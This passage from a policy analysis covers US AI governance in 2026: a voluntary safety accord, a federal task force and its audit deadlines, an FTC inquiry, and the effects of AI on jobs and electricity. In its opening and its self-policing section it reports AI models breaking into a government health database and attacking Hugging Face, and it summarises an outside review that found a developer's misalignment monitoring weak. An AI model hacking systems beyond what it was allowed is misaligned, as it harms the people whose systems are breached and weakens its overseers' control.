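Xi's visit also drew attention to the idea of a channel that Washington and Beijing could use to contact each other when an AI model causes trouble across a border. An OpenAI model had already got into an Australian government health database. If a model under test in California broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to work out whether it was an accident or an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation.

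The weakness is that the US government could share only what it knew. OpenAI reportedly took days to notice that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the accord doesn't require companies to report incidents to officials. The Chinese government would also have reason to doubt an American assurance that a break-in was accidental, especially if the model had copied something valuable.

### The Super Intelligence Force

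At the lunch, Trump had talked of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. The three vice chairs are Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

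The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump told the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026).

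The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff about a month into the force's work.

Unlike the August framework, the force gives companies a single group to deal with, but its charter is very broad. The force has to protect the public and also keep America ahead, so it will sometimes have to choose between a delay and a release, and Trump didn't say which aim comes first.

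The force has no legal power over AI companies. Its influence comes from its members' other jobs. Pete Hegseth can designate a supplier as a supply chain risk, and Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue companies. Anthropic has particular reason to be wary, because Michael wrote the memo behind its first designation. He is now one of the officials it talks to about its compliance with the accord.

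None of the publicly named members is an AI safety researcher, and all except Sacks are senior officials with demanding jobs. They can borrow experts from CAISI or the NSA, but CAISI would have to spread its few testers across six companies.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord got its first dates on 3 December, when Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met the six companies. A Trump administration official gave the dates to Semafor, and the White House published them on X that evening (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

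| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, who reads the findings and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
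| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee doesn't meet or finds a breach |

The dates are an improvement on the September accord because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The order of the steps is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit against. The first auditors may therefore help write the standards they later apply.

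The commitment on board committees has the weakest wording. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January. Directors of companies this size already meet several times a year, so it is hard to see why this step was worded as an aim when hiring an auditor in four weeks was not.

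The most important gap is in the auditors' independence. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and can presumably replace one it finds too strict. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, and regulators have spent decades trying to limit it with rules on what else an auditor may sell to a client and how long one partner may run a client's audit. There are no such rules for auditors of AI models, and no license or agreed method for the work.

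At the same meeting, the force and the companies discussed cryptography, the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which the White House offered as reassurance. The discussion shows that the force is using the accord's meetings to discuss matters well beyond the four layers.

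### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC, whose chairman helps run the force, was also investigating two of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. It had begun the inquiry in the summer, before the accord. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

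Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Breaking a promise that matters to customers can count as deceptive, and the FTC has long used this theory against companies that violated their own privacy policies. The same reasoning might give the accord some legal force. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. A vague promise, such as one to have "robust" controls, would be harder to enforce, and the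 FTC could do nothing to a company that openly withdrew from the accord.

As vice chair of the force, Ferguson helps the companies settle their deadlines, and as chairman of the FTC he can open a case against one that misses them. An official who knows the details of the accord might enforce it better. But a company that expects the FTC to use its audit reports in a case against it has a reason to hire a lenient auditor and put as little as possible in writing. A company may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the force while his FTC staff are questioning its executives.

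Financial regulators also struggle to get companies to be candid, so they sometimes promise lighter penalties to those that report their own mistakes. The FTC could do the same for AI companies without a new law. A written policy would help, because the companies have learned this year not to rely on what individual officials tell them.

### Can the companies police themselves?

Supporters of the accord argue that it leaves developers free to experiment. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance that freedom with regulation, and that innovation includes better ways of making models safe. Monitoring methods change quickly, so a statute that specified today's methods could be out of date within a year, but the companies have agreed to meet regularly and revise their standards.

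OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for this side. The company gave up a major release because of its own tests, without an order from any agency. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The critics think this requires too much trust. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the summer's hacking incidents and said the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Fundraising adds to that pressure. On the day of the signing, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Anthropic was preparing a share sale and had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic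 or existential risks to humanity".

OpenAI's record also contains the best evidence for the critics. While Altman was speaking at the developer conference, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the first break-ins. If so, OpenAI already had people doing part of the work the accord gives to an internal team, and their warnings weren't enough. An internal team needs to be able to go to the board committee when executives ignore it. The committee is supposed to serve that purpose, but the accord doesn't say the team may approach it without the executives' permission.

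An outside reviewer can notice what insiders miss or prefer not to mention. On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers didn't intend.

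METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. As Anthropic makes the models more capable, safety will depend more on the safeguards, which METR doubted would be enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

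Some of METR's doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review supports the accord's decision to bring in outsiders, but it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on what they are asked to assess. METR assessed whether Anthropic's evidence justified its conclusion. An auditor who checked only whether the controls were operating as intended could have given the company a good report because every monitor was on and every alert had been answered. The December deadlines would allow either kind of audit.

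Anthropic is also an easy case. It had written a detailed risk report and let METR examine more than the public could, and it now faces published criticism. A company with more to hide could hire a less curious auditor, keep the results to itself, and still comply with the accord. The critics are therefore right that self-policing will work worst at the companies where it matters most, but they are wrong if they think this makes the four layers useless. Congress could keep all four and add a rule on who may audit, a duty to publish the findings, and a penalty for ignoring them. The draft that senators were negotiating in September went further by including a power to block a model outright. A requirement to publish audits would be much easier to pass, and it would already expose a company whose auditor had asked the wrong question.

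## Jobs, data centers and growth in the talks with industry

At the September 2026 lunch, Trump and the executives also discussed data centers and what the companies would do for the towns around them. The four layers of the accord concern safety, so the commitments on jobs, electricity bills and growth are in other plans, pledges and private programs. The administration first set out plans for workers in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

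### The Action Plan's promises to workers

The administration told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub and lead "a sustained Federal effort" to study how AI was affecting jobs. CUPA-HR, which represents college human resources staff, quoted the passage at the time. The department was to publish regular analyses with the government's statistical agencies and prepare for "a range of potential AI impact levels", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

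The Department of Labor listed three further tasks: to pay for rapid retraining of people who lost jobs to AI, explain how existing funds could help workers who might lose theirs later, and test new ways into entry-level work. The retraining money had to come from available discretionary funding, since only Congress can appropriate more. Treasury's task concerned a tax break that helps only people who still have an employer. It was to make clear that many AI courses count as educational assistance, which employers can give their staff tax free, as Coppes explained in *White House Unveils AI Action Plan*.

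The hub missed its planned launch in January 2026, a date that Keith Sonderling, then the deputy labor secretary, gave in his post *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. At the end of April, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, was still promising it in "the coming months". He told FedScoop that many companies had agreed to share data they had never before given to the public or the government.

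The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised data and insights, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The page contains no findings and still describes the hub as something that "will be" a research laboratory. Anthropic is not on the list, although four months before the Action Plan came out, it had asked the government to measure AI's economic effects.

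The Department of Labor carried out more of the training work. It announced that it had published an AI Literacy Framework and issued guidance on using existing federal training money. It also launched a website on AI apprenticeships and offered a national contract to add AI skills to apprenticeship programs. It joined the TechAccess program through an agreement with the National Science Foundation. The program plans up to 56 state and territory centers for AI training and advice, which could receive up to $224 million, according to ExecutiveGov. Most of this training teaches people to use AI, which should help an accountant whose firm adopts the technology but does much less for a graduate the firm no longer needs to hire.

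Two senators wanted to require the research hub by law. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and he and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, were still seeking support for it at a hearing in July 2026. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and let the department hire AI experts. Sharing data on AI use would be voluntary for companies, but employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

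### What the companies asked for and offered

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for better government statistics. It wanted the Census Bureau to ask people how they use AI at work and at home, and businesses which kinds they use and for which tasks. The company had just started the Anthropic Economic Index, which compares how people use Claude with a federal database of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic acknowledged that its data had limits. An index of this kind can show that programmers use Claude to fix code, but not whether their employers hire fewer programmers as a result.

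Anthropic also wanted the White House and Congress to examine how AI might change the tax base, the income and activity that the government taxes. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk who earns $80,000 a year with software that costs $20,000. The government loses about $12,000 in payroll taxes and about $9,000 in income tax. If the insurer keeps the savings as profit, it owes roughly $14,000 more in corporate tax, and the software company may pay some tax too. The clerk may soon find another job and pay taxes again, so the loss is serious only if many displaced workers don't. But payroll taxes finance Social Security and Medicare, which could run short even if the government's total revenue did not fall.

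The largest request concerned energy. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. To meet that target, it suggested faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, and power plants on federal land. These proposals suited the administration. One of the three orders Trump signed with the Action Plan was meant to speed up federal permits for data centers.

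Amodei went further than his company's submission in a May 2025 interview with Axios. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest.

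A year later Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation helped fund RAISE US, a nonprofit meant to help workers. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026 with $500 million and hoped to raise $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Bank of America also take part. The founders chose to work with states and large employers instead of the federal government, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, as Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

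RAISE US plans to test wage insurance. If a clerk who earned $70,000 has to take a job that pays $50,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay $10,000 a year, usually for a limited time. The clerk can then accept a lower-paid job quickly instead of waiting for a better one. The group also plans to test short courses, help for people who want to start a business, and incentives for companies that retrain staff instead of laying them off.

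A study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programs, cited by Axios, found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. They may still have gained in other ways, such as better pay. But if people are retrained because AI will take their jobs, it matters whether AI can take their new jobs too. Amazon has spent more than $1 billion teaching its workers new skills while speeding up the automation of its warehouses.

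Other companies paid to train workers they needed themselves. Meta put $115 million into a program that guarantees its graduates a data center job, and Google put $50 million into the skilled trades. A task force backed by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, made broader recommendations in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the 19 recommendations covered subjects including labor data, support for workers and the distribution of economic gains, and the task force wanted action ideally within 12 to 24 months. The recommendations do not bind Nvidia or the government.

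### The administration's case for growth

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council saw clear leaders emerging again, this time in AI, and presented deregulation and new infrastructure as the way to keep America among them.

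AI News (2026) reported a claim that AI investment raised GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) put the boost at 0.4 percentage points for the whole of 2025 and forecast about the same for 2026. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things. Imported equipment is a common reason for such gaps. When a company buys $1 billion of foreign-made chips, the purchase adds $1 billion to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports when they calculate GDP.

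Both figures mostly measure the building of AI rather than its use. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. The claim that AI will make the country much richer depends on productivity, or output per hour of work. In February Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, predicted that a surge in productivity could lift growth above 4% early in 2026.

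In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that recent productivity gains probably came from causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The building boom had raised the prices of data center inputs such as memory chips. The economists finished most of their analysis in June and were not speaking for the Federal Reserve.

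On the day of the September lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and praised the executives for bringing "unbelievable growth", the Associated Press reported. Sonderling had written that the greatest challenge for workers "will likely not be job loss" but the speed of change. But Raimondo told the Associated Press that unemployment could rise far enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy".

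### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies the labor market, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off"; employers had never hired them.

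The drop of 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the 1.5 million is the difference between a forecast of about 33.4 million jobs without the slowdown and the actual number, about 31.9 million. That difference would disappear if the normal growth of white-collar work had slowed by only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019. An aging population or lower immigration could account for some of that slowing, with or without AI.

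The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap. The timing supports this explanation, since finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, and few companies could have reorganized their offices around it within weeks. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told the Senate hearing in July that some of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the main generative models appeared.

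The figures on job advertisements are better evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share barely changed across the whole economy, so higher interest rates alone don't explain the drop well. But the industries that adopted AI fastest may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021, and comparing industries can't separate the two causes. The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle for the report, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

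Carollo and colleagues called the effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed". Both this finding and the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs can be correct if AI accounts for only a modest share of those jobs. In October, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) cited experts who thought jobs had held up far better than industry leaders had forecast, even in fields that seemed vulnerable. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya also thought the warnings were overblown and expected that AI could create more work than it destroys.

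The evidence so far fits the skeptics' view better than Amodei's, though the period he named runs until 2030. The figures also end in June, so they can't show how employers responded to the large improvements in models during 2026.

Palagashvili suggested linking surveys of companies' AI use with their records of hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare two similar insurers, one that uses AI heavily and one that doesn't, and see whether the first hires fewer clerks. The Department of Labor's hub could do this if its partners share enough data. The layoff disclosures in the Banks bill would help less, because they wouldn't show when a company stops hiring without laying anyone off.

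Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, thought the government should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He wanted to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. The plan depends on those gains arriving and on Congress finding a way to tax them.

### Data centers and electricity bills

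Voters were angrier about data centers than one might expect from the job figures alone. A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and communities across the country opposed new ones because of their power demand, utility costs and other local effects. The opposition came from both parties and was a problem for Republicans before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

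A data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. It needs new lines and substations, and a utility may spread their cost over all its customers. It also competes with those customers for power, so prices rise if nobody builds new plants in time. If a data center needed $400 million of new grid equipment in an area with a million households, and the households paid for all of it, each would pay $400 plus interest over the life of the equipment. They would still be paying even if the data center closed after five years.

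On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the equipment that delivers it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic and Nvidia, which signed the September accord, did not sign the pledge.

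If the seven companies keep the pledge, households in the example would not pay the $400 million. Supplying the power is harder because a new plant can take years to build. A data center that opens before the plant does has to buy electricity from the same market as everyone else, so the company could pay all its bills and still raise its neighbors' prices for a while.

Officials also described the benefits differently. David Sacks said in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) that the companies had pledged that new data centers "would not increase electricity prices for residential consumers". Trump said, "We're bringing down all of the costs." Companies could keep the pledge Sacks described without lowering anyone's bill. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge* (2026) noted that Trump had not yet met his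 campaign promise of cheaper electricity, and the Associated Press's *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) found that he offered few details.

The pledge is not a regulation, as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* pointed out. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* described the approach as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates". A household whose bill rises therefore can't rely on the pledge as it could on a law. State regulators, who approve most of what utilities charge, could make the promise binding by putting the same terms into the rates for large customers. They could do that without the pledge, but a company that has signed it will find it awkward to object.

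The promises at the September lunch were vaguer, and Trump gave no amounts or dates. He said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, and that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". He predicted that data centers would become "very popular", and suggested that if the opposition continued, companies would have to build overseas or elsewhere. Trump had a political interest in both the companies and the voters. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million.

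### Where the talks produced commitments

The companies and the government went furthest on electricity and training, and made the fewest commitments on sharing AI's gains.

| Subject | Most specific result by December 2026 | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Power for new data centers | Seven companies signed a pledge to supply new power and pay for grid equipment | State regulators, if they adopt the terms |
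| Help for communities near data centers | Trump said executives had agreed to help schools or reduce energy costs | Nothing known |
| Data on AI and jobs | 41 organizations promised data to a federal hub that has shown no findings | The Banks bill would make the hub compulsory, but company data would stay voluntary |
| Training and support for workers | Federal programs and the $500 million behind RAISE US | The terms of each contract or grant |
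| Taxes and sharing the gains | Amodei's token tax and the recommendations of the Nvidia-backed task force | Nothing, unless Congress acts |
| Growth and total employment | Forecasts and predictions | Nothing |

Bargaining power probably explains much of this difference. A county worried about electricity bills can often refuse a building permit, which denies the company a site it needs. A graduate who can't find a first office job has nothing to withhold, and often can't tell whether AI had anything to do with it.
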